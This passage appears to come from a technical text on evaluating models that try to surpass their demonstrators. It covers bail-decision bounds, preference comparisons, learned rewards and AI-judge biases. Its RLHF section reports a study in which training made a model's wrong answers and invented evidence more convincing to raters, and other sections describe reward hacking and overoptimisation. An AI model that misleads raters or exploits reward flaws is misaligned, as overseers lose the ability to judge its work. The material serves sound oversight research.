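When an evaluator can't justify assumptions about the missing outcomes, it is more honest to report a range of possible results than a single figure. In the example of the lenient judge, 90 of the 900 released defendants reoffended, and nobody knows how many of the 100 who stayed in jail would have. If the judge had released all 1,000, between 90 and 190 would have reoffended.

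Chen and colleagues study when random assignment of cases to judges allows an exact answer. They treat the assignment as an instrumental variable, something that affects the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. With two judges, their formula divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases. The lenient judge released 100 more people than the stricter one and had 20 more failures, so the formula gives 20% as the share of all defendants who would reoffend if released.

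But 20% of 1,000 is 200, more than the maximum of 190. The formula fails here because it assumes, roughly, that the extra people a lenient judge releases are as risky as defendants in general, when they are likely to be riskier, since judges release the safest people first. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions behind the exact answer overly strong, and derive bounds for cases where they don't hold.

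D'Amour gives a simple formula for how wide the bounds must be when an evaluator compares a model with one set of human decisions:

width = (1 + *l*) × the share of cases in which the person refused and the model would accept

Here *l* is how bad an unnecessary refusal is relative to a harmful acceptance. Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad (*l* = 1), and a model would release 100 of 1,000 defendants whom the judges jailed. The model avoids 100 of the judges' mistakes if all 100 defendants would have behaved well, and makes 100 new ones if they all would have reoffended. The difference between the model's error rate and the judges' is therefore uncertain by 20 percentage points, however many records the evaluator has.

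If a model never releases anyone the judges jailed, its bounds have zero width. A model that learned to release many people whom judges jail needlessly could be a great improvement, but its bounds would be very wide. The records provide the least information about a model that often chooses options its demonstrators didn't try in those cases.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to demand cash bail or release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores defendants' risk from their age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge received this recommendation in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases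 and made the final decision in all of them.

Randomly assigning people to two decision methods lets us calculate the difference between the methods' error rates, even though neither rate is known. An error is either a release that goes wrong or a restriction on someone who would have behaved well. The second kind can't be observed, but random assignment gives both groups about the same number of people who would behave well, so the method that releases more of them must restrict fewer.

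In the contraction example, the lenient judge released 900 people, of whom 90 reoffended and 810 didn't. The stricter judge released 800, of whom 70 reoffended and 730 didn't. The lenient judge therefore made 20 more harmful releases but jailed 80 fewer people unnecessarily, for 60 fewer errors in total. But if a harmful release is five times as bad as an unnecessary jailing, the lenient judge did worse, because 20 × 5 is more than 80. Contraction avoids having to weigh the two kinds of error by comparing a model and a judge with the same release rate, so that whichever makes fewer harmful releases also makes fewer unnecessary jailings.

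In the trial, the judge's decisions agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's error rate.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the PSA would have done alone. In the 943 cases where the judge didn't see the PSA's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it 284 times. In 195 of these, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the outcome was observable. In the other 89, or 9.4% of the 943, the judge demanded cash bail and the PSA would not have. By D'Amour's formula, these 89 cases alone leave a range of about 19 points. The researchers narrowed this range by using known outcomes from both halves of the trial. They found that the PSA alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting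 missed court dates and new violent crimes.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the New York study, because the two tested different things. The New York study tested a machine learning model with the same jailing rate as the judges. The PSA is a simple points score, and its recommendations were much harsher. In the cases where the judge worked alone, the PSA's recommendation was cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge imposed it 25% of the time. A system that restricts more people will usually restrict more of them unnecessarily, and this was the PSA's most common additional mistake compared with the judge. The trial is good evidence against following the PSA's recommendations in Dane County, but weak evidence about what a better model could do, or the same scores with a higher threshold for cash bail.

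### When the records run out

Demonstrators often agree completely on some kinds of case, so the records contain no exceptions to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. They propose accepting the human decision as correct wherever people almost always decide the same way. They constructed data in which the experts' confident refusals were correct. A model trained only on known outcomes did poorly on those cases, and a test that also used only known outcomes did not reveal this.

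Counting every disagreement with a unanimous human decision as the model's error is sensible if the aim is to catch a model that makes absurd decisions in cases absent from its training data. But this method can't show that a model has surpassed its demonstrators, because it would also count an improvement on a unanimous decision as an error. The researchers acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a misconception.

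An evaluator can sometimes reach a conclusion that holds whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study whether an existing algorithm could be replaced by one that is at least as accurate for each of two groups and treats them at least as equally. They measure accuracy by the error rate and equality by how often each group receives a given decision. For some existing algorithms, their method can construct a single replacement that, under every possible set of missing outcomes, is more accurate for both groups and no less equal. The evaluator can then recommend the replacement without knowing how accurate either algorithm is.

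The same paper gives exact estimates with confidence intervals if the evaluator can assume that the record contains everything relevant to both the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of producing a known outcome. Its methods are new, and the researchers are still preparing software and applications to real data.

Far fewer records are usable when a task involves a series of decisions. Suppose a doctor adjusts a patient's treatment 20 times, and at each step doctors make the model's choice 80% of the time. Only about 1% of patients will have received the model's choice at every step (0.8²⁰), so importance weighting would have to estimate the model's results from that 1%. A model that agreed with doctors 95% of the time would match the whole treatment of 36% of patients, but it would also have fewer chances to improve on the doctors' decisions.

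Evaluators should report the share of the model's decisions that fall outside the record, along with the estimate for the rest. If the model is more lenient than its demonstrators in only a few types of case, a small trial with human oversight can focus on those. The trial also has to check whether people follow the model's advice, because estimates from records assume that they do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations they received about which employment programme would suit each jobseeker.

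## Asking people which result is better

When there are no outcomes to measure, or when the quality of the work is itself the outcome, an evaluator can ask people to judge. In a preference comparison, a rater sees two outputs for the same task, such as two summaries of an article, and picks the better one. If one output is the demonstrator's, the rater can still prefer the model's.

As Cunningham points out, people can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce, so their preferences can identify work better than the demonstrator's. This advantage depends on the task. A club player choosing between two quiet chess moves has to do much the same analysis as during a game, so asking which move they prefer adds little to watching them play.

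### Running the comparison

As in a trial of outcomes, the model and the demonstrator should get the same tasks and information, and raters shouldn't know who produced which output. Raters should see the outputs in random order, since some people favour whichever they read first. The demonstrator's work has to be among the candidates, because a model can beat every other model and still be worse than the person it learned from. If there are several demonstrators, raters should also compare the demonstrators' outputs with one another to show how often one competent person beats another.

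Removing names from outputs doesn't always hide who produced them. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare work by AI models with work by people. The researchers warn that these graders may have recognised some models, because OpenAI's often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An evaluator can ask raters afterwards to guess who produced each output, then check whether they preferred the outputs they thought came from people.

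Raters need enough skill to judge the task, and the evaluator can test that skill beforehand on cases with known answers. They also need written criteria, for example on whether a factual error outweighs a clumsy layout. They should be able to declare a tie, so they don't have to invent a difference, and should give a reason for each choice. No one should judge the same task twice, because they may judge better the second time.

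Specific criteria help raters agree. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), pairs of business experts graded the same answers. Their overall quality ratings correlated at only 0.29, but their marks on a checklist of requirements correlated at 0.52.

Disagreement between graders pulls the win rate towards 50%. Graders in GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time. If there were no ties and their mistakes were independent, each grader would pick the better output about 82% of the time (0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71). A model that was truly better on 90% of tasks would then win only 76% of comparisons. Shared mistakes are worse, because they can push the win rate either way without causing disagreement.

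### From votes to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model turns preference comparisons into a strength for each candidate, written θ. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The evaluator finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so the evaluator can set the demonstrator's strength to zero.

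Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve in different units:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400)

A difference of 1 in θ is about 174 Elo points. Traditional Elo updates ratings after every game, whereas the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to all the comparisons at once, so their order doesn't matter.

Suppose raters prefer a model's work to the demonstrator's in 120 of 200 comparisons, each on a different task. The win rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 points, so the 95% interval is about 53% to 67%. In Elo points, the model's lead is 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70, with an interval of 22 to 121. If each tie counts as half a win, 110 wins, 20 ties and 70 losses also give a win rate of 60%.

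With 80% power, an evaluator needs about 200 comparisons to detect a true win rate of 60%, and nearly 800 to detect 55%. Collecting that many gets expensive when the work is complex. In GDPval, each comparison took an expert more than an hour.

The Bradley-Terry model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should beat C 69% of the time. Real preferences don't always follow this rule. Raters might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for layout and C to A for brevity, and no set of strengths can reproduce such a cycle. Comparing a model directly with the demonstrator is therefore safer than comparing them through a chain of other models.

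A win rate also doesn't measure how large an improvement is. Suppose two models are each compared with the demonstrator on 100 tasks. The first model's reports match the demonstrator's except for a slightly tidier layout, and it could win all 100 comparisons. The second model's reports are equally good on 95 tasks, where raters split evenly, but avoid a ruinous mistake that the demonstrator made on each of the other five. It wins only 52.5% of comparisons, though it is far more valuable. Converting the win rates to Elo doesn't help, because it only changes the units. Evaluators should also ask raters how much better the winner is, for example by asking how many hours it would take to bring the loser up to its standard, and count serious errors separately.

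### Summaries and professional work

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reported an early case of a model beating human references, which were short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Raters preferred a model's summary to the reference 43% of the time when the model was trained only to imitate the references. A model about a tenth of that size was preferred 61% of the time after further training on people's preferences, and a larger one trained in the same way reached the 70% mentioned earlier. The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users, and correcting for length lowered the 70% to about 65%, so length accounted for some of the lead but not most of it.

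GDPval applies preference comparisons to professional work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the human answers. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation saw the request, its background files and the unlabeled competing answers. In the published version, each model answered 220 tasks three times, and three people graded each answer. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, though repeating a task adds less information than using a new one would.

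The best of the seven models tested in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. A later *GDPval* presentation at the 2026 ICLR conference put the leading model at about 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, don't include GDPval. Using its own adaptation of the tasks, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but those ratings aren't comparable with OpenAI's win rates.

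Counting ties as successes makes models look better. If raters declare a tie in 20% of comparisons, a model that is as good as the professionals wins 40% and loses 40%, so it wins or ties 60%. In general, an equally good model wins or ties (1 + *t*)/2 of its comparisons, where *t* is the share of ties. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9%, which would be consistent with equality only if about 70% of its comparisons were ties. Claude Opus 4.1 lost more often than it won, however many of its comparisons were ties.

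A win rate also combines different qualities into one number. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for the look of its documents and GPT-5 for accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work and inspect its layouts raised its win rate by 5 points and removed black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs. This helps anyone who has to send the PDFs to a client, but it is weak evidence of better advice. Evaluators can use the graders' reasons to report accuracy and presentation separately.

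GDPval's tasks also come with all the necessary context, whereas professionals often have to find out what a client needs. Patwardhan and colleagues report that models did worse when given less context. A high win rate is therefore good evidence that a model can produce the document, but weaker evidence that it can do the job.

### When experts preferred the human answer

EuroExec produced the opposite result. Its 413 questions describe business decisions in Europe, such as whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. For 33 of them, the question's author also wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts graded it blind alongside answers from six models. An answer "solved" the question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for quality and met at least 60% of the checklist. These are the results for people and the two best models:

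| Answers to the same 33 questions | Solved | Checklist met | Quality (1 to 5) | Average rank out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 | 1.76 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.4% | 54.8% | 4.04 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 51.0% | 3.80 | 3.68 |

Graders put the human answer first in 74% of rankings. Its average rank of 1.76 means that 0.76 of the six models ranked above it on average, so a typical model beat the human about 13% of the time. (Fable 5 solved 56.9% of all 413 questions, but people didn't answer most of those, so 39.4% is the fair comparison.)

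The design favoured people in two ways. First, authors had to rewrite each question or its checklist until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. This removed questions that were easy for models, but there was no similar filter for questions that were hard for people. Second, whoever wrote the human answer had also written the checklist, so they knew exactly what the graders would look for, while the models were given only the question.

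The scores suggest that knowing the checklist mattered a lot. People led Fable 5 by 40 points on the checklist but by only 0.29 on the five-point quality scale. The experts' preference for the human answers is more convincing, though they had also marked the answers against the checklist. A better test would have a different expert answer each question without seeing the checklist, and would include questions that models find easy.

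Both studies tested GPT-5.5, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict. In both, the person who set the task also supplied the human answer, but only EuroExec's graders marked answers against that person's checklist. OpenAI also gave its models web search and a tool for running code in the original GDPval tests, while the models in EuroExec had no tools. The two results are compatible if models now match professionals on many well-specified documents but still miss considerations that an experienced manager would raise. EuroExec can't show how large that weakness is, because it selected questions on which a model did poorly.

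### Rating paths instead of drivers

Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, publishes a driving test that reuses one set of human judgements for every model. *WOD-E2E* (2025) introduced the test. Trained raters scored possible paths for a car in difficult situations. Each path starts with 10 points, loses some for each fault, and needs at least 6 to count as safe and feasible.

Each test scene has three rated paths. A model's rater feedback score depends on how closely its planned path resembles them and how highly they were rated, according to *NoRD* (2026). The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) contrasts this with measuring the distance from the recorded driver's path. If the driver braked behind a parked van but raters also liked a path around it, a model that goes around the van can get a good rater feedback score.

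The rater feedback score still measures similarity to three rated paths, because nobody rates the model's own path. A path better than all three would get no credit for the improvement. Small differences between models are also hard to interpret. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists two leading systems at 7.84 and 7.856, and NoRD lists another at 7.986. To find out whether any of them drives better than people, raters would need to compare its paths directly with the recorded drivers' paths, without knowing which was which.

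### Style that looks like ability

Raters can mistake a good imitation of the demonstrator's style for the demonstrator's knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models to copy answers from ChatGPT, the demonstrator. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

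Tests with known answers gave very different results. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the largest model scored 20% before it learned to imitate ChatGPT and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The models had learned how ChatGPT writes. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and when ChatGPT used a list, the imitator also used one 81% of the time, up from 13%. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge saw confident, well-organised answers and missed the errors.

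The paper's negative conclusion about imitation applies less widely. Its models improved from 20% to 27% on the factual questions when they trained on similar questions instead of general conversations. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that smaller models became much better at mathematics by imitating worked solutions from its R1 model. But the crowd workers' ratings remain inadequate, because an evaluator still has to distinguish imitators that have gained knowledge from those that have gained only the style.

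One remedy is to include style in the Bradley-Terry model. The evaluator adds a term for the difference in length, headings or lists between the two answers:

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + β × (style of A − style of B)

β measures how much raters favour the style, and the strengths θ are what remains after correcting for that preference. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous chatbots, introduced a similar correction in 2024, which lowered GPT-4o mini in the ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The correction can also remove real quality, since an answer may be longer because it covers something the other left out. It can't detect errors either, so if two answers have the same style and one is false, a rater who can't tell which one is still guessing.

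### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The problem may get worse when developers train a model to win approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people are predicted to like, on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to judge whether the choice was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it.

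Training made raters approve the model's outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often raters accepted wrong outputs, counting only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from judgements on the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
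| Reading, from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these settings, raters misjudged 42.9% of all outputs before training and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than chance. The raters weren't careless; when judging programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and cited invented evidence that was more believable, and its faulty programs passed the simple tests that raters tended to write.

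Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this experiment. The training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. When the researchers restored the text in one of the two reading settings, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

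Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The raters in the original experiment did accept more wrong outputs, so that experiment is still good evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect, or that the effect is usually so large. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

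Whether raters can detect convincing errors matters more to an evaluator than where the errors come from. If approval rises after training, the evaluator needs a separate test of correctness to tell whether the work improved. Raters who judged the old model's outputs accurately may misjudge the new model's, so the evaluator has to check their accuracy again.

### Helping raters judge

Giving raters more time is the simplest remedy. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions, so careful readers could settle questions that raters often got wrong in three minutes. But the experiment didn't vary the time limit, so it doesn't show how many errors a longer one would prevent.

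Specialists can catch errors that other people miss, but an evaluation that uses them still needs several raters. In EuroExec, grading six answers to one question took about five hours, and experts in the same field still often disagreed about quality.

Checking facts separately helps because it keeps writing style from affecting the judgement. One group can check each claim against sources while another judges whether the answer is useful. In Gudibande and colleagues' study, a set of questions with known answers was enough to detect a fall in accuracy that did not show up in crowd workers' preferences.

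AI critiques can point raters to possible errors. *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people who saw model-written critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries. Critiques can be wrong, so raters should have to confirm each flaw in the original text.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this on reading questions with judges who couldn't see the passage. The judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate in which software checked quotations against the passage. They were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. A single persuasive model can hide its mistakes, but in a debate its opponent can win by pointing them out.

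These results may not carry over to a model that has learned to hide its errors. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of assistance, with the exception of Saunders and colleagues' work, don't test it on subtle, misleading mistakes. Debate also needs evidence that the judge can check, and two models that share a false belief may never argue about it.

If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones even with help, their preferences measure persuasiveness. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one argues more confidently and wins 65% of comparisons. Adding raters would make the 65% more precise, but it still wouldn't reflect a difference in accuracy. Before trusting a win rate, an evaluator should therefore mix in equally difficult cases with known answers, including the model's own convincing mistakes. If raters choose the wrong answer in these cases as often as the right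 one, the win rate isn't evidence that the model has surpassed its demonstrator.

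## Scoring results with a learned reward or an AI judge

Most developers can't afford expert comparisons like GDPval's for every version of a model, so they often use another model to score the work. This can be a learned reward, which a developer trains to give higher numbers to better work, or an AI judge, which is usually a general language model with instructions for grading. Either can score thousands of outputs cheaply. But both learn much of what counts as good work from people, so their scores may become unreliable once a model is better than those people.

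### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Suppose a driver records three laps at average speeds of 60, 70 and 80 km/h. An imitator trained on all three will drive at about 70. If someone ranks the faster laps higher, a developer can fit a reward that rises with speed. That reward gives a lap at 90 km/h a higher score than any demonstration, so a program trained to maximise it can surpass the driver.

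*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) describes a method of this kind called T-REX. A neural network assigns a reward to every situation, and a run's score is the sum of its rewards. For each ranked pair of runs, training raises the Bradley-Terry model's probability that the higher-ranked run is better, using the scores as the runs' strengths.

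Rankings help because many different rewards can fit unranked demonstrations. The traditional approach, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is the best possible, but even a reward that gives every situation the same number meets that condition. A ranking rules that one out, and each further comparison removes more candidates. Brown and colleagues show that if the comparisons were random, seven would be enough to eliminate 99% of the possibilities. Real comparisons are less informative. For example, if the faster laps were also the smoother ones, you can't tell from the ranking whether speed or smoothness mattered.

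The paper also gives a condition that guarantees better results than the demonstrator's, for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

best possible value − demonstrator's value > *b* + 2*e* / (1 − γ)

Here *b* measures how far the trained program's behaviour is from the best possible behaviour, *e* is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step adds 2 to the right-hand side. Under this condition, a poor demonstrator is easier to surpass than a good one. An evaluator can't normally check the condition, because *e* covers every situation, including those that no demonstration reached.

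### Ranking by adding noise

D-REX, the paper's main method, produces the rankings without a person. For the Atari video games, it worked as follows:

1. Brown and colleagues trained a behaviour clone on ten recorded games.
2. They had the clone play with some of its actions replaced by random ones, using five noise levels from 2% to 100% and playing 20 games at each.
3. They labelled every game with less noise as better than every game with more. The 100 games gave 4,000 ranked pairs.
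4. They fitted a reward to these pairs, as in T-REX.
5. They trained a new player by reinforcement learning to maximise that reward, over 50 million frames of play.

The third step assumes that noise makes play worse. Brown and colleagues checked this against the true scores in seven games and two simulated robot tasks, and as noise increased, performance fell almost steadily towards that of random play. The assumption is reasonable whenever the demonstrator is much better than random.

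But the noise only shows how the clone's behaviour differs from random behaviour. If the driver brakes needlessly before every bend, the clone will too, and noise will disrupt the habit. Needless braking is then more common in the less noisy runs, so it may increase the learned reward. The demonstrators in these experiments were partially trained programs, so the results don't show how well D-REX copes with people's habits.

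D-REX also uses only the order of the noise levels, so a comparison between 2% and 25% noise counts as much as one between 2% and 100%. In *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, Huo, Wang and Xu weight each comparison by the difference in noise and report better results than earlier methods on Atari games and simulated robots.

### Testing the reward beyond the demonstrations

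Brown and colleagues tested whether the reward stayed accurate above the demonstrator's level. They collected better runs from programs that had trained for longer than the demonstrators, and compared each run's predicted score with its true score. The two correlated fairly strongly in most tasks. This supports using the reward to rank runs, but not to measure how much better one run is than another, because the researchers had rescaled the predictions to match the range of the true scores.

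They then compared the players trained on the learned reward with the demonstrators:

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 188 | 188 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 248 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 |
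| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. In every game except Pong, it also beat a player rewarded only for staying alive, so in most games the learned reward captured more than survival. However, for each figure, the researchers picked the best of three training runs by true score. An evaluator with only the learned reward couldn't make that choice and might end up with a worse player.

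The two extreme results show how a learned reward can mislead. In Pong, the demonstrators won by 3.7 points on average, while the player trained on the learned reward lost by 9.5. In Q*bert, the player found a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. This counted as a success because the true reward was the game's own score, but it probably wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted a program that plays Q*bert well.

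When there is no true score, the usual way to test a reward is to train a model on it and see how well the model does. Wang, Ou and colleagues point out in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that this mixes up the quality of the reward with the quality of the training. They instead take pairs of better and worse runs, clone the behaviour in the worse runs, and improve the clone in small steps until it behaves like the expert who produced the better ones. This gives a series of models in a known order. A candidate reward scores runs by each model, and the evaluator calculates the rank correlation between the order of its scores and the known order.

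The proof that every step is an improvement assumes that the expert is optimal, so the series ends at the expert's level. A reward that gets this order wrong is clearly faulty, but one that gets it right may still be wrong about anything better than the expert. In the driving example, the test could confirm that a reward gives 80 km/h a higher score than 60, but not that it scores 120 correctly.

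### Overoptimisation

The car never went fast enough to leave the track in the ranked laps, so the fitted reward keeps rising with speed, and a program that maximises it will drive off the track at the first bend. Researchers call it overoptimisation when a model's learned score keeps rising while its true quality falls.

Answers that exploit a rare flaw in the reward become common as the optimisation gets stronger. Suppose a model writes several answers to each question and the one with the highest learned reward is selected. One answer in 1,000 is worthless but exploits a flaw that earns it the top score. A worthless answer is selected about 1% of the time with 10 answers per question, 63% of the time with 1,000, and over 99% of the time with 5,000. The average learned score of the selected answers rises throughout. An evaluator who had checked 100 random answers would probably have missed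 the flaw.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect by having one large reward model stand in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised against those, and tracked the large model's score as the truth. For choosing the best of several answers, the gain in true quality followed the curve

gain = *d* × (α − β*d*)

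where *d* measures how far the choice has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward. The gain is largest at *d* = α/2β and has disappeared at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data weakened the effect.

The same thing happens with human raters. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised their summarising model too hard against its learned reward, people liked the summaries less, though the reward predicted they would like them more.

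The reward used in training is a poor choice for evaluating the finished model, because training favors outputs that exploit the reward's flaws. A second reward trained on the same comparisons is only slightly better, since it probably has some of the same flaws. The evaluator needs a measure that training didn't use, such as outcomes or careful human judgements, and should apply it to several checkpoints from the run. If the learned score rises from one checkpoint to the next while this measure falls, the earlier checkpoint is the better model.

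### AI judges and their biases

An AI judge can score one answer at a time or pick the better of two. Scoring ten models takes ten judgements per question, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90. Comparisons can detect smaller differences, since a judge that gives most good answers 8 out of 10 can't separate them by score. However, the verdict in a comparison may depend on which answer comes first.

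*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges pick the same answer from a pair when the order is reversed. Across 1,120 pairs, Llama3-8B was inconsistent on 76%, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25%. Some of this inconsistency is random, since a judge can also give different verdicts when it sees the same order twice.

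These are small models, but larger ones also had this problem when the answers were similar. Feng and colleagues compiled an easy set of questions, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with six answers from a single model. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard set. Even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases there. Comparing two checkpoints of one imitator is more like the hard set.

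If a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time when two models are equally good, the model always shown first will appear to win 60% of comparisons. Showing each pair in both orders and counting a split verdict as a tie removes this advantage, but it doesn't reveal which answer the judge would have preferred without the bias. Feng and colleagues found that having the judge write its own grading criteria first reduced inconsistency by 16%.

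Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) compared a GPT-4 model with itself, which should give a win rate of 50%. Telling one copy to be verbose raised its win rate to 64%, and telling it to be concise cut the rate to 23%. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 42–52%. Some of this preference may reflect real quality, as with human raters.

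A third bias is towards the judge's own outputs. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that when fine-tuning made models better at recognising their own summaries, they also favoured those summaries more strongly. A judge that prefers its own work isn't necessarily biased, since its work may be better. To measure the bias, an evaluator can compare the judge's verdicts with those of people on the same pairs. If the judge chooses its own answers 60% of the time and experts choose them 50% of the time, the bias is 10 points. The safest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than any of the models it compares.

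These biases are easy to look for, but it is harder to notice when a judge shares the demonstrator's mistakes. One way to use a judge is to have it answer the questions, then score other models by how often they agree with it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this can reverse a ranking. If every question has two options and each model is right wherever the judge is right, the best model gets the lowest score, because each additional right answer contradicts the judge. Demonstration accuracy fails in the same way when a model corrects its demonstrator's mistakes.

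Real models don't fit that pattern exactly, but the ranking of ten leading models still changed considerably when Dorner and colleagues marked them against the answers of Llama-3 70B, which is right 79% of the time on the general-knowledge test MMLU. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, left the ranking almost unchanged. A more accurate judge can therefore be worse at ranking models than a less accurate one if its mistakes all favour the same models.

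### Checking the judge

Developers usually justify a judge by how often it agrees with people, but a judge with high agreement can still be quite biased. If its verdicts are correct on a share *r* of outputs, its mistakes could all go in the same direction, making its average score too high or too low by up to 1 − *r*. It could overrate one model and underrate another by that much, so it is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). Dorner and colleagues note that the judges used on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, agreed with experts 85% of the time. At that rate, the guarantee would require a difference of more than 30 percentage points, although most judges will do better than this worst case.

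Agreement is also a poor measure when questions have several reasonable answers. Evaluators typically ask several people to rate each item, take the majority rating as correct, and count how often the judge matches it. Suppose the raters and the judge would all accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" as a reasonable label for a post. If they have to pick one, most raters might pick "not toxic" while the judge picks "toxic". The test would record an error, even though they all accept both labels.

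Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, tested five commercial models as judges of whether comments were toxic. The judge that ranked best in the usual test performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for items with more than one reasonable answer. They suggest asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. The evaluator should also test the judge on the quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate. If that is the share of a model's outputs that are toxic, the judge's share should match people's, and agreement on individual items matters less.

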